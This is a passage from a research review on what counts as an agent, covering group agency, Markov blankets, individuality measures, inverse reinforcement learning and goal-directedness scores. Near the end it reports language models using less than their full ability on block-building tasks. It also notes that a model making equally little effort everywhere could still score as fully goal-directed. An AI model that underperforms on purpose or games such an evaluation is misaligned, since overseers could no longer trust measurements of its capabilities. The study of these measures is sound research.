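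The case for collective agency under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is algebraic and doesn't depend on these errors. The sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form that the model assumes for the country, so the country is a best responder. Since an exact translation exists, the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's training rather than from any failure of the country to act as one agent.

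The low error is weak evidence in the case of median voting too. Nothing guarantees such a match there, but the translation is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Suppose a machine sets each country's pollution by looking up the citizens' preferences in an arbitrary table. If it gives one country a level of 2 when the world total is 10, and we have set that country's sensitivity at 0.36, we can set its appetite at 11.2, because 11.2/2 − 0.36 × 10 = 2. The same calculation works for every country and every entry in the table, so if we can choose the appetites freely, we can make the five countries look like perfect best responders whatever the outcomes are, as long as they are not random.

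The low error for median voting shows that the network could learn the pattern from its examples, which is useful for prediction. The result would be better evidence of agency if the model had also beaten a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any agents, but Jørgensen and colleagues compare the model only with the baseline.

A stricter test would let each country's appetite depend only on its own citizens. In the simulation, the network sets each country's appetite using the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, so a reaction to foreigners can appear as a change in the country's own goal. Under the stricter test, changing only foreigners' preferences would not change the country's appetite, and the model would have to predict the country's reaction from the world total. The researchers did use changes of this kind to estimate the sensitivities for the first two systems,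 but they report how accurate the estimates were only for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, where they know the true values.

Under random dictatorship, the model's error is large mostly because it has to predict pollution without knowing who will decide, which is also why the baseline does almost as badly. Once chance has picked the dictators, each country does exactly what one citizen wants, and that citizen is a perfect best responder with a utility function of the right form. A model in which each country's goals changed at random from one vote to the next would fit better. The country may act very consistently on any given day, but it has no stable goal of its own.

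### Whether predicting the group is enough

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require more than successful prediction for agency. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require an agent to have representational states such as beliefs, motivational states such as desires, and a capacity to process these states and act on them. They argue that companies, trade unions, governments and churches can meet these conditions. Pettit uses the example of a robot to explain why an agent needs representations. To achieve a goal in different situations, the robot must register what is particular about each one and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

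Together, the actor and critic arguably also meet List and Pettit's three conditions for agency. The critic's predictions represent the world, the actor's tendency to follow the highest prediction functions as a motivation, and the connection between them turns predictions into actions. Neither meets all three conditions alone. The one-agent model doesn't show how the two meet them together, because it leaves out the critic.

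The accounts can give different results for a committee. Suppose three directors agree that their company should expand only if demand will grow and costs will stay low. One believes both, one believes only that demand will grow, and one believes only that costs will stay low. A majority accepts each claim, but two of the three vote against expanding. The board's official views now contradict its decision, so it is hard to say what the board believes. Someone who sees only whether the company expands might notice nothing odd and could even find a utility function that fits the board's decisions.

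A market is a harder case. Suppose three buyers would pay up to 6, 4 and 2 for a unit of some good, and three sellers have costs of 1, 3 and 5. In a competitive market two units change hands, which gives the largest possible total gain, 6. If the second seller's cost rises to 5, only one unit changes hands, and the total gain is again the largest possible, now 5. A single agent who wanted to maximise the total gain would make the same choices, but none of the buyers and sellers needs to care about the total gain or know what it is.

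According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory in philosophy explains intentional action by the mental states and events that cause it. By that standard the market doesn't act, since nobody's desire for the total gain causes the trades. But the encyclopedia adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency, so failing this standard doesn't settle whether the market is an agent. List and Pettit's conditions don't clearly settle it either. Prices arguably represent how scarce things are, but it is hard to find anything in the market that represents the total gain as a goal.

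The definition requires a rational response to every setting of the other mechanisms, which largely answers the objection that a group might look rational by luck in a purely behavioural test. A crowd that happened to move like a well-drilled team on one afternoon would fail. But nobody can try every setting, and the voting simulation sampled its interventions from a single fixed distribution.

*Explaining collective agency* (2025) argues that the main evidence for what a group believes and wants should be the beliefs, desires and intentions of the members involved in its internal processes. It opposes the view that an interpreter can treat a group as a black box, ignoring its inner workings as she would ignore a person's brain processes.

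Suppose two petrol stations keep their prices high because each owner expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. When costs or demand change, the stations set the same prices as they would if one company owned both, so a model with a single profit-maximising agent predicts their prices well. But if one owner finds a way to give secret discounts, she will probably use it, whereas a single company would have no reason to undercut itself. Talking to the owners would reveal this before either tried it.

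This supports the article's advice about evidence, but the owners' intentions matter because they help predict what the stations would do after a change nobody has made yet. If the modeller counts secret discounts among the allowed interventions, the single-agent model is unfaithful and the behavioural definition gives the right answer. If she doesn't, the two stations are one agent only for changes in costs and demand.

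The same approach doesn't work for the market. As long as the market stays competitive, it responds to changes in costs and in what buyers will pay just as an agent who wanted to maximise the total gain would. Anyone who denies that it is an agent therefore has to require something besides the right responses, such as a representation of the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for such a requirement, since they don't claim that rational, goal-driven behaviour is all there is to agency.

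## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

Kenton and colleagues' test labels the mouse's choice of direction as a decision, but it doesn't determine which part of the world makes that choice. The label would be the same whether the agent were the mouse's brain, its whole body, or its body plus its gut bacteria. Some researchers have proposed statistical criteria for locating the agent's boundary, and others have studied what changes when that boundary moves.

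### Markov blankets

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilistic graphs. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain the background with a version of his alarm example. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off an alarm. A power surge can also set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear the alarm, though John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

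A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables whose values, once known, leave nothing more to learn about it from the rest of the model. In a causal graph without loops, the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The phone calls are outside it because they are only evidence about whether the alarm went off.

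The surge belongs here, even though it neither causes movement nor results from it, because it affects what we can infer from the alarm. Suppose the chance of movement is 10%, given what we know about the burglar and the cat, the chance of a surge is also 10%, and the alarm sounds whenever there is either. If we hear the alarm, the chance of movement rises to 53% (0.1/0.19). If we then learn that there was no surge, it rises to 100%, and if we learn that there was one, it falls back to 10%.

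The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use Markov blankets to mark the boundaries of living things. Their free energy principle is a mathematical framework in which a system that persists acts as if it were minimising free energy, a quantity that roughly measures how badly the system's implicit model of the world fits what it senses. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* explains that the blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. In a bacterium, the sensory states might be those of its surface receptors, and the active states those of the flagella it swims with. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has a blanket, from a single cell to a human being, and that many systems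 with blankets can assemble into a larger one with its own blanket.

### Whether a blanket is a physical boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses two kinds of blanket. In Pearl's use, a blanket is part of a model, and the person using the model can use it to identify which variables she can ignore. In much of the free energy literature, a blanket is a physical boundary between an agent and its environment. They call these "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets". They argue that the success of the mathematics doesn't justify treating a Pearl blanket as a Friston blanket, which requires further philosophical premises.

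In the mouse graph, D → X → U, the Markov blanket of the mouse's choice (D) is X, the square where it ends up. If we add a variable for the mouse's legs between D and X, the blanket becomes the legs, although the mouse hasn't changed. Every other variable in the graph also has a blanket, even U, which only represents whether the mouse gets the cheese.

The published replies disagree about how far the objection goes. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) find the distinction helpful but think there is a continuum between treating blankets as tools and treating them as real boundaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the objection should go further, because Friston blankets don't do what is claimed for them even if we accept them as a theoretical construct. According to *There is no "inference within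 a model"*, neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling the debate between internalism and externalism.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) brings in interventions. It argues that a thinker needs a causal model of its own boundary to work out the consequences of its actions, and it concludes that where the blanket lies depends on the observer. The small graph, D → X → U, implies that D and U are unrelated once we know X, but so does U → X → D, so observation alone can't tell the two apart. The blanket of D is X in both graphs, but X is an effect of D in the first and a cause of D in the second. If D were the inside of an agent, X would be an active state in the first graph and a sensory state in the second. Someone would have to intervene on D or X to find out which.

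Defenders of the free energy principle have also faced doubts about how common blankets are. In *On Bayesian mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) reply that essentially all physical systems have them. They cite proofs that, for a broad class of random systems, the probability of at least an approximate blanket tends to one as the system grows. This helps a theory about everything that persists, but it makes blankets less useful for finding agents, since the rock in the pipe would have one too.

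Blankets also don't single out one boundary per organism. Allen and Friston (2018), in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, call the boundaries of a blanket "essentially relative and variable" and describe an almost endless series of blankets within blankets, such as one around the brain and others around systems inside it. Someone still has to choose which blanket to study and which variables to describe it with. Spector and Graham (2022) complain that the free energy principle, as presented in the debate, doesn't point to any variables at either the high or the low level.

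### Systems that predict their own future

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) starts from persistence instead of shielding, and proposes that an individual is a collection of processes that carries information from its past into its future. Its method doesn't rely on membranes or reproduction, so that visitors to another planet could use it without knowing what life there looks like.

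Their measures use mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Let S be the present state of the candidate system, E the present state of its environment and S′ the system's next state. The three main measures are:

- organismal individuality, A* = I(S′; S), which is how much the system's present tells us about its future
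- colonial individuality, A = I(S′; S | E), which is how much the system's present tells us if we already know the state of the environment
- environmental determination, nC = I(S′; E | S), which is how much the environment tells us if we already know the state of the system.

Krakauer and colleagues analyze an example where the system and the environment each have two states. They vary how strongly the system's next state depends on its own state, on the environment and on the combination of the two. The extreme cases below are simpler than theirs. Each assumes that we observe many copies of the system and that both states are equally common.

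| What the system does | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its state while the environment changes at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies an environment that changes at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switches state only when a randomly changing environment is "on" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matches an environment that never changes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the system and the environment together predict the next state perfectly, but neither predicts anything alone. Krakauer and colleagues associate this dependence with microbes, which they think store little information about their surroundings and adapt by constantly interacting with them. In the last row, the system already contains the information it needs about its environment, as a well-adapted organism does.

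A rock does well on the first measure. In a collection of rocks of two widths, each rock's width today perfectly predicts its width tomorrow. Krakauer and colleagues say that individuals also need some ability to correct disturbances, and that this helps distinguish living things from merely physical ones, but their three measures don't test for that ability.

To find an individual's boundary, we compare ways of dividing the variables between system and environment. Bourrat (2023) points out in *A coarse-graining account of individuality* that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions, or more than a million for 20 variables. In the preprint of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) suggested widening the system until adding more variables no longer improves how well it predicts its own future. They argued that adding an organism's metabolism to a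 description of its movements would help, but adding another organism's limbs probably wouldn't.

However, Krakauer and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that A* and A never fall as the system grows. Suppose two mice ignore each other and each carries one bit of information into its future. The pair has an A* of two bits, so it scores higher than either mouse, even though neither mouse helps us predict the other. Krakauer and colleagues say that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size. They don't propose one, since they aim to offer several views of individuality and not to find the best division.

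A penalty could come from Bourrat's account. In his view, we should treat a collection of parts as an individual if doing so reduces the computation or measurement needed for some prediction, and especially if it allows predictions that we couldn't otherwise make. He describes a model by Libby and colleagues in which fungi and algae can combine into lichens. When computing power is limited, tracking the populations in less detail can be worth the loss of accuracy. This gives a reason for stopping at one boundary instead of another, but the reason depends on what someone wants to predict and how much computing power they have.

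The measures also require data. Krakauer and colleagues assume that someone has already measured suitable variables over a suitable period, though they hope that searching for individuals will itself show which variables and timescales are useful. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to groups of species. It defines each group's environment as the total population of the other species and leaves out non-living factors.

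*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) develops an alternative for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule and contain patterns without membranes. It measures the information in a single pattern rather than across many observations. Two exact copies of a pattern contain the same information, so comparing their contents can't distinguish them. The paper instead distinguishes them by how much information they share under interventions, which brings the method closer to the causal tests for agents.

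### What changes when the boundary moves

In reinforcement learning, researchers have to draw the boundary before they can state the problem. A program that learns to play a video game usually receives a shrunken version of the screen. Jiang (2019) notes in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that we can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program runs the same way in both cases, but the choice may change its optimal value function, which gives the reward the agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible.

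Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If we draw the boundary so that the agent receives the situations as distinct, their values are 1 and 0. If we draw it so that the environment merges them before they reach the agent, there is one situation with a value of 0.5. A program that always estimates 0.5 is wrong in every situation with the first boundary and exactly right with the second. A standard theorem then guarantees the program an average reward of at least −0.5 with the first boundary and at least 0.5 with the second. Its actual average is 0.5 in both cases, since it has only one action to take.

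The best policy can also change. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a program picks one of two coins, someone tosses it, and the program wins if it guesses the result. The first coin lands heads 90% of the time and the second 50%. A camera photographs the result, but a filter blurs the photo so much that heads and tails look alike.

If the filter belongs to the environment, the agent learns nothing from the photograph. Its best policy is to pick the first coin and guess heads, which wins 90% of the time. If the filter belongs to the agent, the agent receives a sharp photograph, and an optimal policy wins every time with either coin by reading the answer from it. Jiang points out that demonstrations of such a policy can be useless to a learner that receives less information. Here, a player who can see the result has no reason to prefer the first coin, so copying that player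 wouldn't teach the program which coin to pick.

Where we draw the boundary matters for the causal definitions of agency that require a best response. A program that picks the first coin and guesses heads is a best responder with winning as its goal if the filter is outside it, but not if the filter is inside. However, Jiang shows that the average reward of any fixed policy, measured from the start of the task, is the same wherever we draw the boundary. This program wins 90% of its games and would switch coins if someone swapped their biases, whether or not we count the filter as part of it.

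The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. If she feels her way across a dark room, she uses the stick to act and to observe the floor, but if she runs her fingers along it to check for cracks, she observes the stick itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) report in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that Anna Harutyunyan used the example in a 2020 essay to show that we can plausibly draw an agent's boundary with the stick inside or outside. They use it to support their broader claim that agency depends on a chosen frame.

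We can't use Markov blankets to choose between these boundaries. In the dark room, influence runs from the floor to the stick, then to her palm, then to her brain. Once we know the state of her palm, the stick and the floor give no further information about her brain. Likewise, once we know the state of the stick, the floor gives no further information about her palm or her brain. So her palm is the sensory part of a blanket that leaves the stick outside, and the stick is the sensory part of a wider blanket.

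### A bacterium, a person with a stick and a firm

Some of the verdicts on these three cases come from the literature. We derived the others by applying the criteria ourselves, and the table marks those as inferred.

| | Markov blankets | Information theory of individuality |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Kirchhoff and colleagues: it has a blanket, as every living system does | Krakauer and colleagues: microbes are colonial individuals |
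| Person with a stick | Inferred: there are blankets with the stick inside and outside | Inferred: the stick is included if it improves prediction by more than the penalty for size |
| Firm | Inferred: there are several blankets, as with the stick | Inferred: a firm could qualify, but its boundary depends on the data and the penalty |

The literature offers ways to study a firm's boundary more than it settles where that boundary lies. Bruineberg and colleagues list work that uses blankets to study how organisations survive, including a dissertation on firms. Krakauer and colleagues expect their method to reveal individuals at the level of societies, but don't apply it to a firm. Suppose a firm pays another company to deliver its goods and hears about its customers only through the drivers. The drivers are in much the same position as the stick. They may also help predict the firm's sales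 next week but not next year, after the contract has ended. The causal test for a collective agent doesn't settle whether the drivers are part of the firm either, since the modeller chooses which low-level variables to group together.

The two criteria agree most clearly on the bacterium. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) reports that bacteria also meet an influential definition of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires a system to establish its own individuality. But a bacterium need not be the only individual present. Krakauer and colleagues want to allow that a whole microbial mat may be an individual, and Barzegar and colleagues similarly count both an ant and its anthill as agents, depending on the scale.

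The bacterium is probably the easiest case because almost everything that enters or leaves it has to cross its membrane, which lasts as long as the cell does. Many different choices of variables and timescales should therefore put the boundary in roughly the same place. These choices matter much more for the person and the firm, because the person can put down her stick at any moment and the firm can change its delivery company.

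## Judging an agent description by what it predicts

After choosing a boundary and a set of variables, a modeller can ask whether calling the system an agent helps predict what it does. Kenton and colleagues check whether the system responds when the consequences of its behaviour change. Other researchers start with the behaviour alone and ask how well a goal explains it, but for any behaviour there is some goal that explains it perfectly.

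### Some goal always fits

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and always goes right. A utility function gives each direction a number, and going right is optimal whenever right's number is at least as high as left's. The numbers could be 1 for right and 0 for left, or 100 and 0, or 3 and 3. The last pair is a constant utility function, under which any behaviour is optimal.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal when an agent makes a series of decisions. Oh explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, that for the policy to be optimal, the agent's action must lead on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would. A state's value is the total reward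 the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose the mouse moves between two squares, always heads right, and gives each step's reward 90% of the weight of the step before. If the right square gives a reward of 1 per step and the left square gives 0, being on the right is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Being on the left is worth 9, because the mouse gets nothing on the first step and then moves right. For any pair of rewards, the difference between the two values equals the difference between the rewards. Heading right is therefore optimal whenever the right square's reward is at least as large as the left's, which includes the case where the reward is constant.

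Watching the mouse in more situations can narrow down the possibilities. If it also goes left when the cheese is on the left, a preference for the right can't alone explain its behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. They show that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching such an agent pursue the same reward with two different degrees of patience, or in sufficiently different environments.

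This assumes we know how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. If the mouse prefers one of two directions, there are four possible planners.

| Planner | What the mouse does if it prefers right | What it does if it prefers left |
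|---|---|---|
| Rational | Goes right | Goes left |
| Perverse | Goes left | Goes right |
| Always right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Always left | Goes left | Goes left |

Four entries in the table match a mouse that goes right. The mouse prefers right in two of them and left in the other two, so we can't infer anything about its preference from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces that behaviour.

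More observations don't remove this ambiguity. A mouse that reaches the cheese in every maze might like cheese and be good at getting it, or hate cheese and be equally bad at avoiding it. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't exclude the second one, though most people would reject it as far-fetched. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. A program that describes a planner and a reward also determines the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. Some silly explanations come close to this minimum, such as a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, or a reward for doing whatever the mouse does. The explanation that the mouse hates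 cheese is slightly longer than the one that it likes cheese, since it only reverses two signs.

The result depends on the programming language, because somebody could design a language to make any chosen explanation very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a notion nobody has defined satisfactorily. They conclude that we need assumptions about rewards or planners that we can't get from observation. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

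McGregor, Virgo and colleagues (2024) reach a related result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, which builds on Dennett's idea. They imagine connecting a system to an environment with a condition for success. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and goals together, and the interpretation fits if the system would succeed there as often as possible. Every system has such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) contains the proofs, including one that a system is deterministic if and only if there is an imagined environment where its behaviour is the only optimal one. For a mouse that always goes right, we can define success as going right. But a mouse that tosses a coin is optimal only if both directions are equally good, and then always going right would be optimal too.

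The rock in the pipe is deterministic, so there is a goal that no other behavior would achieve as well. To learn anything from an agent description, we have to compare it with another description.

### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description lists what the system does in response to each input. An agent description gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually do what best achieves it.

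They take three informal examples from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as an agent or as a device. The third example is a computer that plays games. One of the neural networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well by only reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short.

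To make the comparison exact, Orseau and colleagues start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that agent descriptions give to the observed actions, averaged over the possible goals. M_d is the corresponding average for device descriptions. A description that is compatible with almost any behaviour gives each one a low probability, so fitting the observed actions is only weak evidence for it.

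Their test is a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle can move in four directions. A device's action depends on its last action and on what is in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 10^14 possible rules. An agent's goal is one of the balloons, and it takes a best action with some fixed probability. They average over every value of this probability from 0 to 1.

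Suppose the triangle is already heading right and takes ten more steps right through empty cells. Each step is the only best move for reaching a distant red balloon and a bad move for reaching the other three balloons. If the red balloon is the goal, the probability of these ten steps is 1/11. The red balloon is one of four possible goals, so M_g is about 1/44. M_d is 1/286. The triangle is therefore an agent with probability 0.87.

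The table shows the results for Orseau and colleagues' own paths. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a description assigned to the path, so lower is better. A difference of 1 means the path was about 2.7 times as probable under one description as under the other.

| Path | Surprise for devices | Surprise for agents | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
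| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The detour to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's path, because simple reactions would be even less likely to produce it. The switch between balloons also looks like an agent's path, but only because the agent descriptions allow the goal to change. If they didn't, their surprise would be 92.1 and the device description would predict the path better.

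The random path has a 92% probability of coming from a device, but neither description predicts it well. Giving all four directions the same probability at every step results in a surprise of 138.6, lower than either description's. The formula only compares the two descriptions with each other.

The probability also depends on which descriptions are being compared, which Orseau and colleagues acknowledge by calling it subjective. They consider letting the devices include every possible computer program, with shorter programs more likely. A device could then consist of an agent description plus a program that works out what the agent would do, so the advantage of describing something as an agent could never exceed the penalty for that extra program's length. They also suggest penalising programs for long calculations, but if this penalty is too harsh for devices, everything may look like an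 agent, and agents would then need a further penalty to compensate.

Kenton and colleagues object that this kind of comparison can fail when a system has very few actions, and that it can count accidental success as agency. Both objections apply to the formula. Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right in the same situation every day, and its possible goals are the left square and the right square. M_g and M_d are then equal whatever the mouse does. If it goes right ten times in a row, for example, both are 1/11. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at 50% however long we watch.

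A goal has an advantage when it explains behaviour in several situations. Suppose the smell of cheese comes from the left on ten days and from the right on ten others, and the mouse always follows it. A device needs a separate response to each smell, so M_d is 1/121. If the possible goals are reaching and avoiding the cheese, M_g is 1/21, and the probability of an agent rises to 85%. However, the formula doesn't distinguish between the two goals. It averages over every level of competence, including perfect incompetence, so always failing to avoid the cheese fits the mouse's behaviour as well as always reaching it.

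Suppose the triangle that took ten steps right is a toy car that can only drive straight ahead and happened to be facing the balloon. Its success is accidental, but it still gets a probability of 0.87. Moving the balloon would show that the car can't steer toward it, but the formula uses only the path the car actually took.

### Agents against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) compare an agent description with a random guess instead of a device description. They call a decision goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision by assuming it optimises that function.

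An agent may pursue a goal badly, so they first work out what to expect at each level of competence. Among all the policies that achieve a given expected utility, they take the most random one, to avoid assuming anything else about the agent. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with probability

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how strongly the utility influences the choice. The policy is random if β is 0 and perfect if β is infinite. A negative β describes an agent that tends to choose the worse action. The score is the average of

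ln P(action) − ln(1/n)

over the system's actual behaviour, where n is the number of actions and β takes whatever value gives the highest average. MacDermott and colleagues call this maximum entropy goal-directedness. When there are several decisions, they add up the scores.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best value of β is ln 2, which gives the correct probability of 0.8 that the mouse goes towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

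We can also read the score as a measure of evidence. If the mouse reached the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, that result would be about 47 times as likely under the prediction with β = ln 2 as under a coin toss.

This definition solves the problem of constant utilities. If the mouse is indifferent, every policy achieves the same expected utility, and the most random policy is to toss a coin. The agent description then predicts the same thing as the random guess, so the mouse scores 0 however it behaves. For the same reason, a system always scores 0 for a utility it can't affect.

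The measure doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for liking cheese, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving negative scores to policies that do worse than chance. That would separate the two mice, but only by assuming that a mouse that does better than chance wants the cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann say that this kind of assumption can't come from observation.

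The measure also treats means and ends differently from Kenton and colleagues' procedure, which labels only the final goal as a utility. If the mouse's actions affect its chance of eating only through the square where it ends up, it must be at least as goal-directed towards the square as towards eating. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent that aims at something next week will also seem to aim at whatever leads to it tomorrow, so we don't have to look far into the future for evidence of a goal.

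One test of the measure used a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to get from one end of the top row to the other, with a cliff in between and a wind that sometimes blows it towards the edge. The test produced one score for the true reward and another for the best-fitting utility function that a neural network could find. The goal was also enlarged to make the task easier.

| Size of the goal | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
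|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows, because more policies do well on an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is trying. The other score stays high because an optimal agent always heads for the nearest part of a large goal, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does. The search doesn't always find the best function, as the first row shows, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

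In another experiment, the agent chose some of its actions at random. With one random action in ten, it scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function found. With nine in ten, both scores were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 seems low for an agent that usually makes the best move. This is probably because the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, the score depends partly on whether an agent's mistakes fit that assumption.

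The modeller also has to choose which variables the utility can depend on. If it can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because we can define a utility that rewards exactly what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore not be very informative. A system may also score low because the modeller left out the variable its goal depends on, so a low score is only a lack of evidence for goal-directedness.

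One advantage of MacDermott and colleagues' score over Kenton and colleagues' procedure is that the modeller doesn't have to divide the variables into mechanisms and ordinary ones. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the procedure finds an agent if the modeller treats the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if she treats it as an ordinary variable that the mouse can see. Their score is the same in both cases.

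However, the rock in the pipe can still get the maximum score. Suppose it could have had any of ten widths and only its actual width blocks the pipe. If the pipe never changes, the rock always has the optimal width and scores the maximum of ln 10, or about 2.3. If the pipe instead has ten equally common sizes, the rock fits one time in ten. A random choice of width would do equally well, so the rock scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, could help separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this for future work.

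### How hard language models try

A system may score low because it lacks the ability to reach its goal, even if it is trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its ability a model uses. They define

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (achievable performance − random performance)

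where achievable performance is what the model could manage if it made full use of its abilities. If random towers of blocks had an average height of 15 cm, a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and its towers averaged 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 by doing its best.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, but the readings have a typical error of 10%. If a model measures a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each, it will rank them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each block reduces this to about 1%.

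Everitt and colleagues work out what a model could achieve by separately having it estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The other main tasks are to plan how to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build such towers while random events interfere, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

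They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks from three to five. Most models weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, produced a comment that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

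The longer text of the larger tasks doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers led Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to do the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could achieve.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers counted measurements or checked how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. The evidence is limited because all the tasks involve the same simulated blocks and much newer models are now available.

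The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that made equally little effort on both would have low measured abilities and could score 1. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but a model trained to give short answers might stop measuring to keep its answer short.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with measurements inside the model. It first checks an agent's abilities, then changes its environment. The agent's behaviour stayed robust when the changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to achieve one goal as a means to another, but irrelevant features that looked like goals could affect it. The paper also tests whether information about the goal can be read from the agent's internal activity before and after the agent reasons about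 the task. Tests like these can help distinguish an agent that lacks a goal from one that has the goal but can't achieve it.

### Whether these measures are objective

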